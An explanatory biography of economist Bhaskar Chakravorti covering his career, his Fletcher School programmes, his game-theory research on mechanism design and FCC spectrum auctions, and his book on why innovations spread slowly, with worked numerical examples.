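# Bhaskar Chakravorti: career and work of the economist, strategy consultant and Dean of Global Business at Tufts University's Fletcher School

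## Education, posts and the move to the Fletcher School

Bhaskar Chakravorti is an economist and former strategy consultant. He is Dean of Global Business at the Fletcher School, the graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University in Massachusetts, where he is also a professor of the practice. He runs the school's Institute for Business in the Global Context, which he founded in 2011, and chairs Digital Planet, a research programme on digital technology and artificial intelligence. According to his official Fletcher School profile, he also consults for the World Bank and writes regular columns for *Foreign Policy*, *Harvard Business Review* and *The Indian Express*.

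He came to these posts after an academic career in game theory and about sixteen years in consulting. Most of the dates come from a single CV, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, posted in 2017 (Brookings' *Bhaskar Chakravorti*). Because the CV is his own account, it is a good guide to when he held a post but a weaker one to what he achieved there.

### Delhi, Tata and Rochester

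Chakravorti earned a BA in economics at St. Stephen's College, Delhi, in 1980 and an MA at the Delhi School of Economics in 1982. He discussed those years on *The Indianness Podcast* in 2026. In EIN Presswire's press release on the episode, *From Delhi to Digital Planet* (2026), he credits St. Stephen's less for its classes than for its debates and friendships. His contemporaries there included the historian Ramachandra Guha, the economist Arvind Subramanian and Ajay Banga, later president of the World Bank.

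From May to July 1982 he trained as an officer in the Tata Administrative Service, the management corps of the Indian conglomerate Tata Group. By his 2026 account, the experience changed his mind about development. He had come from the policy-minded Delhi School assuming that poor countries developed mainly through government planning. At Tata he rotated through steel, hotel and power companies and saw industry contribute directly to development. He recalled that Mumbai had reliable electricity, supplied by a private firm, Tata Power. He concluded that a company can pursue profit and help build a nation at the same time, since it needs customers who are doing well and can grow only if the economy around it grows. This account is a publicist's paraphrase of a memory more than forty years old, about a stay of three months at most, but it is consistent with what he went on to teach.

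He then went to the University of Rochester in New York State on a fellowship and received his PhD in economics there in 1987. His field was game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two petrol stations on the same road provide an example. If both charge a high price, each earns $1,000 a day. If only one cuts its price, it takes most of the traffic and earns $1,200, while the other earns $300. If both cut, each earns $600. Whatever the rival does, a station earns more by cutting, so both cut. Neither can then gain by changing its own price alone, and game theorists call such a set of choices an equilibrium. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good result, since here both owners would earn more if they both kept their prices high.

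Those two owners know everything that matters about each other. Under asymmetric information, some parties know things that matter to the others and keep them to themselves. A textbook case is the used-car market, where sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. Chakravorti (1988) also mentions this case in *Information, Incentives and Rational Expectations*. Suppose half the cars are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000, so the owner of a good car who wants at least $9,000 keeps it. Buyers come to expect only bad cars, the price falls to $4,000, and good cars go unsold even when a sale would have suited both sides.

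"Rational expectations" in the paper's title refers to a solution to this problem. If some traders know the quality of the goods, their trading moves the price, and everyone else can learn something about quality from it. But when there are only a few traders, one who understands this can deliberately distort the price. In his early papers, Chakravorti looked for mechanisms (sets of rules, such as an auction, that turn people's choices into an outcome) under which traders would not gain from such manipulation.

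Chakravorti's dissertation is titled "Information, Incentives and Asymmetric Information" in his CV but "Information, incentives and rational expectations" in a library catalogue. The library's version is probably right, because he gave the same title to a working paper in 1988, a year after his doctorate, and because the CV's version repeats the word "information", as a title typed from memory might. The working paper contains no mention of the dissertation, though, so only the thesis's title page would settle the question.

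### Illinois, Bellcore and Monitor

Chakravorti was an assistant professor of economics at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from July 1987 to June 1991. He taught game theory and economics to undergraduate, MBA and doctoral students, supervised dissertations, and researched incentives and how firms compete.

In July 1991 he moved to New Jersey to join Bellcore, the research company that served the regional telephone companies (the "Baby Bells") after the break-up of AT&T. As a game theorist in its economics group, he did research and advised the telephone companies on competitive strategy, the internet and auctions for wireless licences. A second press release on the podcast, EIN Presswire's *Bhaskar Chakravorti on The Indianness Podcast with Host Sanjay* (2026), places this work at "Bell Labs" and describes him as involved in designing auction systems for wireless spectrum.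 In his CV he lists the employer as Bellcore, "formerly Bell Labs", and claims only to have consulted on auctions. According to the podcast account, he realised at Bellcore that abstract mathematics could solve practical problems, and this drew him into consulting.

He joined Monitor, a strategy consultancy in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July 1994 and stayed until November 2005. By his own account he was leading a team within two months. He was the firm's specialist in game theory and telecoms, and he developed techniques for making decisions under high uncertainty, along with a predictive modelling tool. He reached a rank equivalent to partner in 1997 and was in the first group of partners when the firm became a partnership in 2000. His clients were in technology, telecoms, consumer products and pharmaceuticals. In 2003 he published *The Slow Pace of Fast Change*, a book on why innovations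 take so long to spread.

Chakravorti usually explains what he teaches with a story from his first months in consulting. He says in *Faculty Spotlight* that he travelled across Africa in 1994 and 1995 to find out whether governments and telephone companies would invest in the continent's first undersea fibre-optic network. An early stop was South Africa, where the African National Congress had just come to power under Nelson Mandela. He proposed that the country anchor a ring of cable around the continent, with branches to other countries.

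The next day a senior minister took him aside and asked for a single cable to Malaysia instead. Chakravorti protested that the link would be expensive and carry too little traffic to pay for itself. The minister explained that Mandela had become friends with Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir, and told Chakravorti, "You do not argue with Nelson Mandela." Malaysia had promised help with voter education for an election in which nearly 18 million of 20 million citizens would be voting for the first time, and South Africa wanted to strengthen the relationship.

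Frustrated, Chakravorti went to the engineers and planners at the state telephone company, expecting them to support the spreadsheet analysis. They agreed that the Malaysian cable made no sense, but they wanted a direct line to Northern Europe, and none of them cared about reaching the rest of Africa. They were all white men of the old guard, and Chakravorti came to think that their real motive was to hold on to the world they had known. He and his colleagues redid the analysis to include the geopolitical assumptions and compare several possible networks, and the talks resumed.

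Chakravorti's South African story is good because both sides had a motive that net present value, the consultant's usual measure of an investment, leaves out. It is weaker as evidence of results, because it ends with the talks resuming, before anyone has laid a cable, while his CV lists "the first international fiber optic network reaching most of Africa" among the things his consulting brought about.

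### McKinsey, with Harvard and MIT alongside

Chakravorti was a partner in the Boston office of McKinsey & Company, the management consultancy, from January 2006 to January 2011. The firm elected him to the partnership directly from outside, as he says it did with only 2% of its partners. He advised company heads and boards in technology, pharmaceuticals, clean energy and private equity on growth and on starting new businesses. He also co-led McKinsey's Innovation and Global Forces practices, helped train its project managers in strategy, and sat on the committee that oversaw its 1,200 knowledge and research staff.

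Chakravorti was a senior lecturer at Harvard Business School from July 2008 to June 2010, while he was also a partner at McKinsey and more than two years after he left Monitor. His Tufts biographies mention the Harvard and McKinsey posts together without dates, so readers could mistake them for successive jobs. At Harvard he taught entrepreneurship and innovation to MBA students and senior executives, helped lead a study trip to India's technology sector, and wrote articles and teaching cases on innovation that grows out of crises. He was also a faculty associate at Harvard's Center for the Environment during those two years. His CV does not make clear how he divided his time between McKinsey and Harvard.

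From August 2010 to August 2011 he was also a Distinguished Scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Legatum Center, which studies entrepreneurship and development in low-income countries. He did research there, advised the centre on growth and funding, and worked with its fellows. He was still at McKinsey for the first months of the appointment and spent the rest of it at Fletcher.

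He counts more than thirty Fortune 500 companies among his clients at Monitor and McKinsey, including AT&T, IBM, Merck and Boeing. In his CV, he credits this work with results that include, besides the African network, a new kind of painkiller, a new heart device, a software business that grew inside one of the world's biggest hardware makers, and decisions that "ultimately brought down the cost of solar energy worldwide". He does not tie any of these results to a named client or separate his part from that of the client's staff, so readers cannot check them from the CV. The solar claim is the hardest to credit as it stands, since many manufacturers and governments contributed to that fall in costs.

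### The Institute and "contextual intelligence"

Chakravorti moved to Fletcher in January 2011. Tufts Journal's *New Senior Associate Dean at Fletcher School* announced him as senior associate dean of international business and finance and as head of two existing units, the International Business Center and the Center for Emerging Market Enterprises (listed in his CV as a "Council"). He founded the Institute that year by combining Fletcher's separate business activities, chiefly the Council (a research think tank) and the two-year Master of International Business degree.

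Chakravorti built on work that others had started. The Tufts Daily's *Fletcher introduces new Master of International Business degree* (2007) reported that the degree would open the following autumn under Charles Bralver, who then ran the International Business Center. It also quoted an admissions officer as saying that Fletcher had been combining business with international affairs for thirty years. In 2011 Chakravorti added a single organisation with a stated mission, to "connect the world of business with the world".

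By 2017, according to his CV, he was managing a staff of seven and coordinating the research of fifteen senior fellows. He oversaw admissions, financial aid and the curriculum for the degree, taught its foundation course in strategic management, and had started a course on strategy and innovation. He worked on partnerships with business schools in Hyderabad and Shanghai and with a university in Moscow. He raised money from the Gates, Rockefeller and Citi foundations and from companies such as Tata Motors and Mastercard. The Institute went on to study the costs of cash, a subject in which Mastercard has an interest as a card company.

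In the week of his appointment, Chakravorti told the business-education website BusinessBecause how the Fletcher degree differed from an MBA. In the interview, *New Fletcher Dean*, he disputed American business schools' claims to create leaders and offer global experience. He said their courses turn students into strong analysts in finance or marketing but leave them to pick up the bigger picture by exposure, which most never do. He also said that the teaching centres on America and that a short spell abroad does not fix this. Fletcher would keep the analytical side of an MBA and teach students to connect business with history, politics and the environment. He granted that India's best schools were in some ways ahead, with the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad "much, much, much harder" to enter than Harvard Business School, but he found them even more inward-looking than the American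 ones. As the interviewer remarked, Chakravorti now had a degree to sell, and he based the comparison on his impressions of MBA graduates, without figures comparing their careers with those of Fletcher's graduates.

Chakravorti calls the missing skill contextual intelligence. In *Transcending Boundaries through Contextual Intelligence*, he defines it as understanding the limits of one's knowledge and adapting that knowledge to a different setting. A strategy that works in Boston rests on assumptions about Boston, such as honest courts, passable roads and customers with money, and a manager who takes it to Lagos has to find out which of them still hold. He divides the skill into innovation and inclusion. His examples of innovation are Unilever, which sells concentrated detergents where water is scarce, and the agricultural trader Olam, which works with governments on the infrastructure it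 needs to move crops. Inclusion means investing now in people who cannot yet afford the product, and in the suppliers and institutions that a poor country lacks.

The term "contextual intelligence" predates Chakravorti's use of it. The notes to *In Their Time*, a business history on the publisher O'Reilly's site, trace it to the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who used it in 1988 for the ability to adapt to one's environment and to change it to suit one's skills. Tarun Khanna, a Harvard professor, made a case very close to Chakravorti's in 2014, saying that "best practices don't necessarily travel", as quoted in The Open University's *Khanna's case for contextual intelligence*. Chakravorti's contribution was to organise a degree programme around the idea and to promote it. In his CV he describes it as a "thought leadership and marketing campaign" that he conceived and launched.

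Chakravorti concedes in the essay that when a company spends money on inclusion, its competitors' shareholders benefit too. This is the main objection to his argument. In the language of his doctorate, it describes a game with a bad equilibrium, in which each firm does best by letting another pay for the road or the school, so nobody builds it. Neither petrol station can afford to keep its price high for a similar reason. Chakravorti replies that society is moving towards joint commitments, and he cites the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and the 2015 Paris climate conference. But these are mostly promises between governments, and they do not give an individual company a reason to go first. The same problem applies to the lesson he drew from Tata, that profit and nation-building go together. His argument works best for a firm so large in its market that it collects most of the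 benefit itself, as Tata may have been in Mumbai.

The degree's website, The Fletcher School's *Contextual Intelligence*, presents the idea to students as ten open questions. They include where in Africa growth is most viable, whether mobile phones can lift people without bank accounts out of poverty, and why cash survives when there are cheaper and safer ways to pay. For six of the ten, the suggested material includes something Chakravorti wrote or said, so the programme's public presentation seems to follow his own interests closely.

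### When he became Dean of Global Business

Chakravorti arrived at Fletcher in 2011 and received his present title later, though some accounts date it from 2011. His title was senior associate dean in Tufts Now's *Digital Dominance* (2015), in his 2017 CV, and in his *Scientific American* article *Trust in Digital Technology Will Be the Internet's Next Frontier*, published on 4 January 2018. He is still an associate dean in Brookings' *What India can do to build, bridge and bolster digital trust*, a write-up of a talk he gave in India on 23 March 2018. By 27 June, he was "the dean of global business" in the notes to Harvard Business Review's podcast episode *When India Killed Off Cash Overnight* (2018).

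The change therefore first appeared in print between late March and late June 2018. Tufts may have made it somewhat earlier, since other organisations are often slow to update a speaker's title, and no announcement has been found that gives the exact date. The confusion may go back to his first week in the job, when BusinessBecause called the new senior associate dean "Dean of International Business".

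## Game theory research, 1987 to 1995

As an academic, Chakravorti studied how to design mechanisms for people who know things that others do not. The designer of a mechanism sets the rules but does not control what participants choose, so they must work out the equilibria and check whether the results are good. In 1992 Chakravorti published a proof that no designer can always succeed at this. In 1995 he and three co-authors applied the same approach to the US government's sale of mobile phone spectrum.

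### A limit on what rules can guarantee

One set of rules can have several equilibria. Suppose two business partners each write down plan A or plan B, and a plan goes ahead only if both name it. Plan A would earn each of them $10,000 and plan B $2,000. It is an equilibrium for both to write A or for both to write B, because a partner who switches alone gets nothing. A designer who wants to guarantee a good outcome therefore needs rules under which every equilibrium is good.

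In *Efficiency and Mechanisms with No Regret* (1992), Chakravorti asked whether such rules always exist when people hold private information, a subject he had taken up at Illinois in a working paper, *Mechanisms with no regret* (1988). In the 1992 article he considered two standards for a good outcome. Both require efficiency, meaning that no other feasible division would make some people better off and nobody worse off. The first also requires that nobody ends up worse off than if they had kept what they started with, and the second that nobody would prefer someone else's share.

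Chakravorti applied these standards at the stage when people know their own information but can only form expectations about everyone else's. A used-car buyer, for example, counts as no worse off if the deal was worth taking given the chance of a breakdown, even if the car later breaks down.

Designers may still find good rules for a particular economy, but no method works for all economies. Such a method does exist when everyone knows everything, so private information must cause the problem. An obvious fix is to reveal information during play, as an open auction does by letting people see who is still bidding. But the extra moves can create extra equilibria, some of them bad, so the game has to reveal the information without adding any. Chakravorti developed a theory of what he called "cheap play" to model games of this kind. He also tried the more extreme approach of judging outcomes after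 the fact, but neither approach produced rules that always work.

Palfrey and Srivastava had already reached a similar result in *On Bayesian Implementable Allocations* (1987), showing that with private information, rules cannot in general have equilibria that match the whole set of efficient outcomes. Chakravorti's negative result is stronger because he required only that every equilibrium fall within the set of good outcomes. Palfrey and Srivastava also found that rules can achieve freedom from envy alone under some conditions, so the difficulty comes from requiring efficiency as well.

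In practice, a designer has to use facts about the specific market rather than rely on universal rules, and Chakravorti's next subject gave him many such facts.

### Selling the airwaves

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, used to give away licences to use radio frequencies. Cramton (2002) reports in *Spectrum Auctions* that the FCC took an average of two years to award thirty cellular licences through hearings, and received more than 400,000 applications when it switched to lotteries. In August 1993 Congress told it to hold auctions instead. Milgrom (2024), who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics for his work on auctions, says in his Nobel lecture that the FCC's decision to sell spectrum began the era of designing new auctions, which followed an era of explaining existing ones.

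*Auctioning the Airwaves* (Chakravorti et al., 1995) examined the largest of these early sales, which offered 2,071 licences for a new generation of digital mobile services. Of these, 99 covered large regions and 1,972 smaller areas. Chakravorti had moved to Monitor by the time the article appeared, and his co-authors William Sharkey, Yossef Spiegel and Simon Wilkie were at universities in Toulouse, Tel Aviv and California.

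They began with the revenue equivalence theorem, which the economist William Vickrey first proved in the early 1960s. It covers the sale of a single object under four assumptions:

- The bidders are symmetric, meaning that their values come from the same range with the same odds.
- They care only about their average profit and not about risk.
- Each knows what the object is worth to them, and learning the others' values would not change that.
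- A losing bidder gains and pays nothing.

Under these assumptions, every auction format that gives the object to the person who values it most brings the seller the same revenue on average. Suppose two bidders each value a painting at some amount between $0 and $90, with every amount equally likely. On average, the higher value is $60 and the lower is $30. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, both bid their full value, because a lower bid would not change the price they pay but could lose them the painting. The seller gets $30 on average. If the winner pays their own bid, each bidder does best to bid half their value, so the seller gets half of $60 on average, which is also $30.

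Spectrum does not fit the third assumption, because a licence's value depends on future demand and technology, which nobody knows and which are largely the same for everyone. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to Auction Theory and Inventions of New Auction Formats* (2020) describes Vickrey's setting as rare in practice, particularly for things that people may want to resell.

Chakravorti and colleagues wrote each bidder's estimate as v + e, where v is the licence's true value and e is that bidder's error. The errors average zero, so bidders don't overestimate the value on average. But the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that bidder also has the highest e, because v is the same for everyone.

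Suppose a licence is worth $100 million and each bidder's estimate is equally likely to be $10 million too high or $10 million too low. With two bidders, both estimates are too low one time in four, so the highest estimate is $90 million one time in four and $110 million otherwise, an average of $105 million. A winner who pays its own estimate therefore loses $5 million on average, which economists call the winner's curse. With three bidders the average loss rises to $7.5 million, and doubling the size of the errors doubles the loss.

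Sensible bidders protect themselves by bidding below their estimates, which costs the seller money. They can bid more boldly in an open auction with rising prices, because they see that others are still bidding and so must have high estimates too. The authors therefore thought the FCC was right to choose an auction with rising bids.

They also supported selling many licences at the same time. Suppose two identical licences are for sale. Firm 1 values each at $10 million. Firm 2 would pay $9 million for one but only $1 million more for a second. If the FCC sells them together, Firm 1 takes both for $10 million. If it sells them one after the other, Firm 1 does better to let Firm 2 win the first for $2 million, because it can then win the second for $1 million. The government gets $3 million instead of $10 million, and one licence goes to the firm that values it less.

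### The case for bids on bundles

Chakravorti and his co-authors objected that the FCC took bids only on individual licences. They expected large economies of scale in the new services. A company with many licences could spread the cost of advertising and billing over more customers and use a single technical standard. It would also need cables to carry calls between its radio masts, and only a few companies already had them. Sprint, for instance, carried 10% of US long-distance calls but had enough fibre to carry all of them. Each company's best bundle of licences would therefore follow its existing network, which matched neither the FCC's licence areas nor the whole country.

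An example with two licences, East and West, shows the danger. Company A values the pair at $10 million but either one alone at $3 million. Company B wants only East, which it values at $4 million, and Company C wants only West, which it values at $8 million. A does not know its rivals' values. Hoping to win both licences, it bids past $3 million on each. B drops out at $4 million, so A holds East. Adding West is then worth $7 million to A ($10 million minus $3 million), so A stops bidding at $7 million and C wins West. A has paid $4 million for a licence that is worth $3 million to it.

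A cautious company might foresee this and drop out at $3 million. If C turns out to value West at only $3.5 million, that is also a bad result, because the two licences go to companies that value them at $7.5 million in total instead of to A, which values them at $10 million. Economists call this the exposure problem. An all-or-nothing bid for the pair removes it, since A either gets both licences or pays nothing.

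Chakravorti and colleagues proposed letting each bidder choose a few bundles of licences to bid on, in addition to single licences. After each round, the FCC would work out which combination of bids raised the most money. They cited laboratory experiments in which bundle bidding was more efficient than the FCC's kind of auction when the benefits of bundling differed widely between bidders.

Bundle bids can also fail. Suppose C does value West at $8 million, B has bid $3 million, C has bid $6 million, and A has offered $9.5 million for the pair. Either B or C could beat A by adding $600,000, but each would prefer the other to pay. If both wait, A wins, although the licences are worth $12 million to B and C. The authors replied that many rounds with small raises would ease the problem, because a bidder who adds a little keeps the auction going and leaves less for the other to add. As evidence,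 they said in a footnote that the experimenter Charles Plott had told them of supporting results.

Critics also worried about complexity, since 99 licences allow 2 to the power of 99 possible bundles, a thirty-digit number. Chakravorti and his co-authors answered that only a few bundles made commercial sense and that the FCC could limit how many each bidder named. The FCC was not persuaded because, as Cramton explains, it considered complexity and the waiting game between small bidders worse than the exposure problem.

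The proposal would have suited the regional telephone companies that owned Bellcore, where Chakravorti had worked. The authors expected these companies to be among the few firms that would value large bundles most. Bellcore had issued a version of the article as a working paper in 1994.

### What happened in the auctions

The FCC sold the licences in three auctions between 1994 and 1997. According to Fox and Bajari's *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction* (2013), the winning bids totalled $7.0 billion for the 99 large regions, $10.1 billion for 493 licences reserved for smaller firms, and $2.5 billion for the rest.

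Before the bidding began, Chakravorti and his co-authors had listed signs that would support their argument: expensive bid withdrawals, big companies staying away, alliances between bidders, slow bidding and early resale. Some of these had already appeared. MCI and Time Warner had decided not to take part, and Sprint had allied with three cable companies. But such signs are weak evidence because each has other explanations. An alliance, for example, also removes rivals and so keeps prices down. On resale, Fox and Bajari found few or no licence swaps immediately after the auction for smaller firms, although the rules allowed them.

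Chakravorti and his co-authors also warned, more briefly, that letting small firms pay in instalments would encourage reckless bids, because a firm whose licence proved unprofitable could default and leave the government with the loss. The warning came true when many winners of the auction for smaller firms, who had ten years to pay, could not do so. The FCC took back and re-auctioned many of their licences.

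The first studies contradicted what Chakravorti and his co-authors had argued about bundles of licences. *Synergies in Wireless Telephony* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 1997) examined prices in the first two auctions and found that they were higher where the last rival to drop out held neighbouring licences. Because the price in a rising auction stops when that rival drops out, this suggested that neighbouring licences were worth more together. But the study found no evidence that companies had failed to assemble the sets they wanted, and three bidders achieved national or nearly national coverage. Cramton (1997), in *The FCC Spectrum Auctions*, also concluded that bidders had formed efficient combinations. Ausubel, Cramton and their two co-authors had advised the FCC and several bidders during the auctions, so they too had an interest in the subject.

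Fox and Bajari reached a different conclusion about the auction for smaller firms. They did not trust prices as a guide to value, because bidders can gain by holding back, which economists call demand reduction. For example, if two firms each value two identical licences at $10 million apiece, competing for both drives the price of each up to $10 million and leaves no profit. If each firm settles for one licence, both can buy at close to the opening price.

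Firms can also enforce such restraint. NextWave, the biggest winner, wanted Fredericksburg, Virginia, to complete a cluster around Washington, and outbid Aer Force for it. Aer Force bid again on Fredericksburg and also on Lakeland, Florida, which NextWave had been winning. NextWave regained Lakeland at a 10% higher price and never bid on Fredericksburg again.

Fox and Bajari instead inferred values from who won which licences, assuming that no two winners could have gained overall by swapping a pair of licences. They estimated that the winning bundles were too small and that four large regional licences would have been 48% more efficient. This supports the view of Chakravorti and his co-authors on economies of scale, but gives less clear support for their remedy, because Fox and Bajari attributed the small bundles to small licence areas and possible intimidation, not to the exposure problem.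 The 48% estimate is also uncertain. In *License Complementarity and Package Bidding*, Xiao and Yuan (2019) point out that when Fox and Bajari added prices to their model, the extra value of holding the whole country came to $120 billion, twelve times the total of all the bids, and that Fox and Bajari themselves warned readers about this figure.

The FCC later allowed some bids on bundles. Xiao and Yuan used bids from a 2008 auction to simulate auctions in which companies could bid on both single licences and bundles drawn up by the FCC. In the simulation, the exposure problem shrank and government revenue rose substantially, as Chakravorti and his colleagues would have expected. But bidders' profits fell, and large companies won many more licences at the expense of smaller ones. The 1995 article had covered the trade-off between revenue and competition in mobile services, but not as a drawback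 of bundle bidding.

These studies disagree mainly about how much value the FCC's rules wasted, which a worked example cannot show. Impossibility proofs do not measure the size of a loss either. A well-known theorem shows that private information must prevent some worthwhile trades between a buyer and a seller. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that the resulting loss is at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Chakravorti's 1992 theorem shows that no rules can guarantee a good outcome in every economy, but not how often they fail or how much people lose when they do. In the spectrum sale, the loss depended on how much more the licences were worth together than separately, and economists could estimate that only from bids that nobody had yet made when Chakravorti and his colleagues were writing.

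## The Slow Pace of Fast Change and its account of how innovations spread

*The Slow Pace of Fast Change*, Chakravorti's 2003 book from his years at Monitor, explains why good new products often spread slowly or not at all, and what the companies behind them can do about it. A company with a new product joins a game that others are already playing. It cannot set the rules, as the designers in his academic work can, and can only try to change the other players' choices.

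### Why people stay with a worse product

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is useless to someone whose friends don't have it. The effect can also work through other companies. People buy a video player if there are films for it, and studios release films for it if enough people own one. Either way, a popular product has an advantage that doesn't come from its quality.

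A hypothetical example, not taken from the book, shows how large this advantage can be. Ten people use a product that is worth 1 to each of them for every other user, so each gets 9. A rival product is worth 1.5 for every other user, so each would get 13.5 if all ten switched, but a person who switched alone would get 0. Since nobody gains by switching alone, staying with the old product is an equilibrium, even though everyone would prefer the equilibrium in which all ten use the rival.

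The incentive changes once four people have switched. If only three have, a fourth would get 4.5 from the rival and 6 from staying, so they stay. If four have, a fifth would get 6 from the rival and 5 from staying. From then on, each remaining person gains by switching, and the network effect that held the rival back now helps it.

Chakravorti called the stuck position a "gridlock equilibrium" in a 2003 interview with the magazine *Ubiquity*, according to extracts in Emergic's *Innovating in a Connected World* (2003). He used "fast change" to mean any innovation that makes a fundamental difference to people's lives. The "slow pace" refers to how long such an innovation takes to matter, even when its benefits are enormous.

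He also put a number on the delay, as a joke. According to a reader's review on the retailer Desertcart's listing for *The Slow Pace of Fast Change*, the book opens with a pun on the actress Demi Moore. Moore's law holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months. Under "demi-Moore's law", technology affects a connected market at half that speed. If that means doubling every three years, chips improve sixteenfold in six years while their impact grows only fourfold. Nobody can test this as a forecast without a unit for impact.

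### Reasoning backwards from the endgame

According to the publisher's description on the bookselling site IberLibro, Chakravorti advises innovators to picture a plausible "endgame", a market that has settled around the new product, and work back to the choices that would produce it.

The innovator first describes who the players in the present market are, what each of them does, and why that is their best choice for now. The innovator then does the same for the endgame, which may include players from other industries. An endgame is plausible only if it is also an equilibrium, meaning that each player would want to stay in it given what the others are doing. One Desertcart reviewer adds that Chakravorti's method treats an endgame as out of reach if it fails this check in every market segment.

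Next, the innovator looks for the players whose choices influence the others. In the ten-person example, the company behind the rival needs to win over four people. If all four switch at once, each has three fellow users, worth 4.5, instead of the 9 they had before. Paying the four a little over 18 in total would make up their losses, and the other six would switch without payment. If a single employer chooses the product for four of the ten, the company needs to make only one deal.

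Chakravorti calls such a well-connected player a hub. He advises innovators to avoid competing with hubs and to offer something that makes the hubs' products more valuable. He returned to the subject in a *Harvard Business Review* article, "The New Rules for Bringing Innovations to Market". The Cogwheels blog post *Bringing innovations to market in networked industries* (2004) explains that an innovator who shares a hub's interests can reach a large network with very little effort.

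The last decision is how firmly to commit. The innovator can make a large bet early, keep several options open, or hedge against being wrong. An early bet may persuade others that the change is coming, but it is hard to reverse.

### Emergency calls, Palm and Microsoft

In the same interview, quoted in Cogwheels' *Slow pace of fast change* (2003), Chakravorti gave one of his clearest examples, the emergency call from a mobile phone. When someone rings 911 from a home phone and collapses, the operator can find them from the line's address, which a mobile phone lacks. The technology to locate mobile phones existed, but the mobile companies had to invest in it, the landline companies that carried the calls had to upgrade their networks, and the emergency centres needed systems that could show a latitude and longitude. Each investment was of little use without the others, so Chakravorti thought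 putting pressure on the mobile companies alone would fail.

Chakravorti probably knew this case firsthand. In his CV, he lists American public safety among the subjects he advised on and says his work contributed to the location technology now built into mobile phones.

In the ten-person example, everyone gains if everyone switches. The landline case differs because a company might have to pay for an upgrade that mainly benefits other companies' customers. In that case, it would refuse even if it were certain that everyone else would act. Confidence that others will act solves the first problem, but solving the second takes a payment or a legal requirement. The word "gridlock" covers both problems, so it is useful to map each player's incentives to tell them apart.

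Handheld computers are a less convincing case. The book discusses why Apple's Newton flopped while the Palm Pilot succeeded. In the interview, Chakravorti compared the Palm Pilot with the network computer, a simple machine promoted by Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, that would leave most of the work to a central server. The Palm Pilot worked similarly on a small scale, since it had few applications of its own and synchronised with the owner's PC. It therefore added to a machine people already had, as Chakravorti recommends. But an owner could keep a diary on it whether or not anyone else had one, so at least in its basic uses it did not have to overcome the gridlock that the book is about.

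Microsoft is the book's example of waiting to enter a market. According to another Desertcart reviewer, Chakravorti observes that the company rarely introduced a new kind of application itself. Excel followed the Lotus spreadsheet, Internet Explorer followed Netscape's browser, and the Xbox followed Sony's PlayStation. A hub can let others find out whether a market exists, because its own network will still be there when it enters. The reviewer also lists the MSN portal, which followed Yahoo, and Windows CE, which followed Palm's operating system. Neither came to dominate its market as Excel did, so being a hub did not guarantee that a late entry would succeed.

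The publisher's description of *The Slow Pace of Fast Change*, as listed by the French bookseller Eyrolles, promotes the book with two other companies, presenting eBay as a long shot that caught fire and WebMD as a revolutionary concept that failed. The theory fits eBay well once it was large, because buyers and sellers attract each other, but this does not explain how eBay attracted its first users. WebMD survived as a health-information site, which a reader can use whether or not others do.

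### What earlier economists had shown

Economists had worked out most of this mechanism in the 1980s. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1985 that when buyers care how many others will buy, their expectations help determine which product wins, so one market can have several equilibria. A year later they examined what happens when a company owns the new technology. Such a company can sell cheaply at first to build a network and recover the money later, much as the company in the example pays the first four people to switch.

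In 1985, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked when an industry would get stuck with an old standard, and showed that under some conditions it can still move to a better one. Suppose the ten people choose one after another, cannot switch back, and all know what the products are worth to everyone. If nine have switched, the tenth will too. The ninth can foresee this, as can the eighth, and so on back to the first. The first person therefore switches, expecting 13.5 despite having no fellow users yet, and the better product wins.

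Farrell and Saloner found that the problem returns when people are unsure how much the others want the change. In the example, the first person to switch gets 13.5 if everyone follows and 0 if nobody does, compared with 9 for staying. If those are the only two possibilities, switching is worthwhile only when that person is more than two-thirds sure that the others will follow. The obstacle is private information, which was the subject of Chakravorti's doctorate.

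This also helps to explain his advice. The ten people could free themselves by reasoning backwards if they trusted one another to do the same. Chakravorti instead leaves this reasoning to a single company with a strong incentive to do it, which can then reassure or pay the players whose doubts matter most.

The book's contribution is therefore a procedure rather than a new theory. The early models mostly had similar users choosing between two technologies, and economists used them to study whether markets pick the right one. Chakravorti wrote for a single company dealing with customers, suppliers, partners and rivals, each with different reasons for not changing. Cogwheels compares this with the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity, in which a factory had to reorganise before it gained much from the new power source. In Chakravorti's account, several organisations have to change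 together.

A more basic objection is that people can simply talk to each other. Ten colleagues could settle the choice in the example over lunch. Spulber argues in *Unlocking Technology* that consumer coordination solves the problem of network effects, so consumers do not get locked into inferior technology. If that is right, companies should seldom need an elaborate campaign to displace a worse product. The objection seems strongest where users are alike and can easily reach each other. It is weaker for emergency calls, where the parties would have to agree on both what to do and who pays.

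### Reception and the "best business books" claim

Chakravorti says in his CV that "multiple publications" listed the book among the best business books of 2003. A biography on the development website NextBillion repeats this and adds that the book was an Amazon best-seller on innovation. Neither source names the publications.

Readers can readily confirm only one of the several listings claimed for the book, though the claim may well be true. The entrepreneur Randy Komisar reviewed the book in strategy+business' *Best Business Books 2003* (2003). Booz & Company, a consultancy that competed with Monitor, published the magazine, so the magazine had no obvious reason to flatter a Monitor partner. The book was one of five innovation titles among the 38 new books in the survey's index. The magazine's top choice for innovation was Henry Chesbrough's *Open Innovation*, and its editors described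 the whole list as ["eclectic and subjective"].

Komisar, who said he was no great fan of books that explain how to succeed, called Chakravorti's approach "cerebral". He grouped the book with two others that treat networks as essential to innovation, and thought the history of the microchip supported all three. But he described the argument more than he tested it, and the microchip's history gives little support to any one of the three theories because it fits them all.

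One Desertcart reviewer thought the book original but limited, because Chakravorti does not discuss how companies come up with new products or manage innovation internally, and another found it wordy. The blogger at Cogwheels asked what happens in a market that has not settled yet, and gave bioinformatics as a possible example. The question is fair because Chakravorti's method begins by describing an existing equilibrium. A young industry may have no equilibrium to break, and the danger is instead that customers split between several products or wait to see which one wins.

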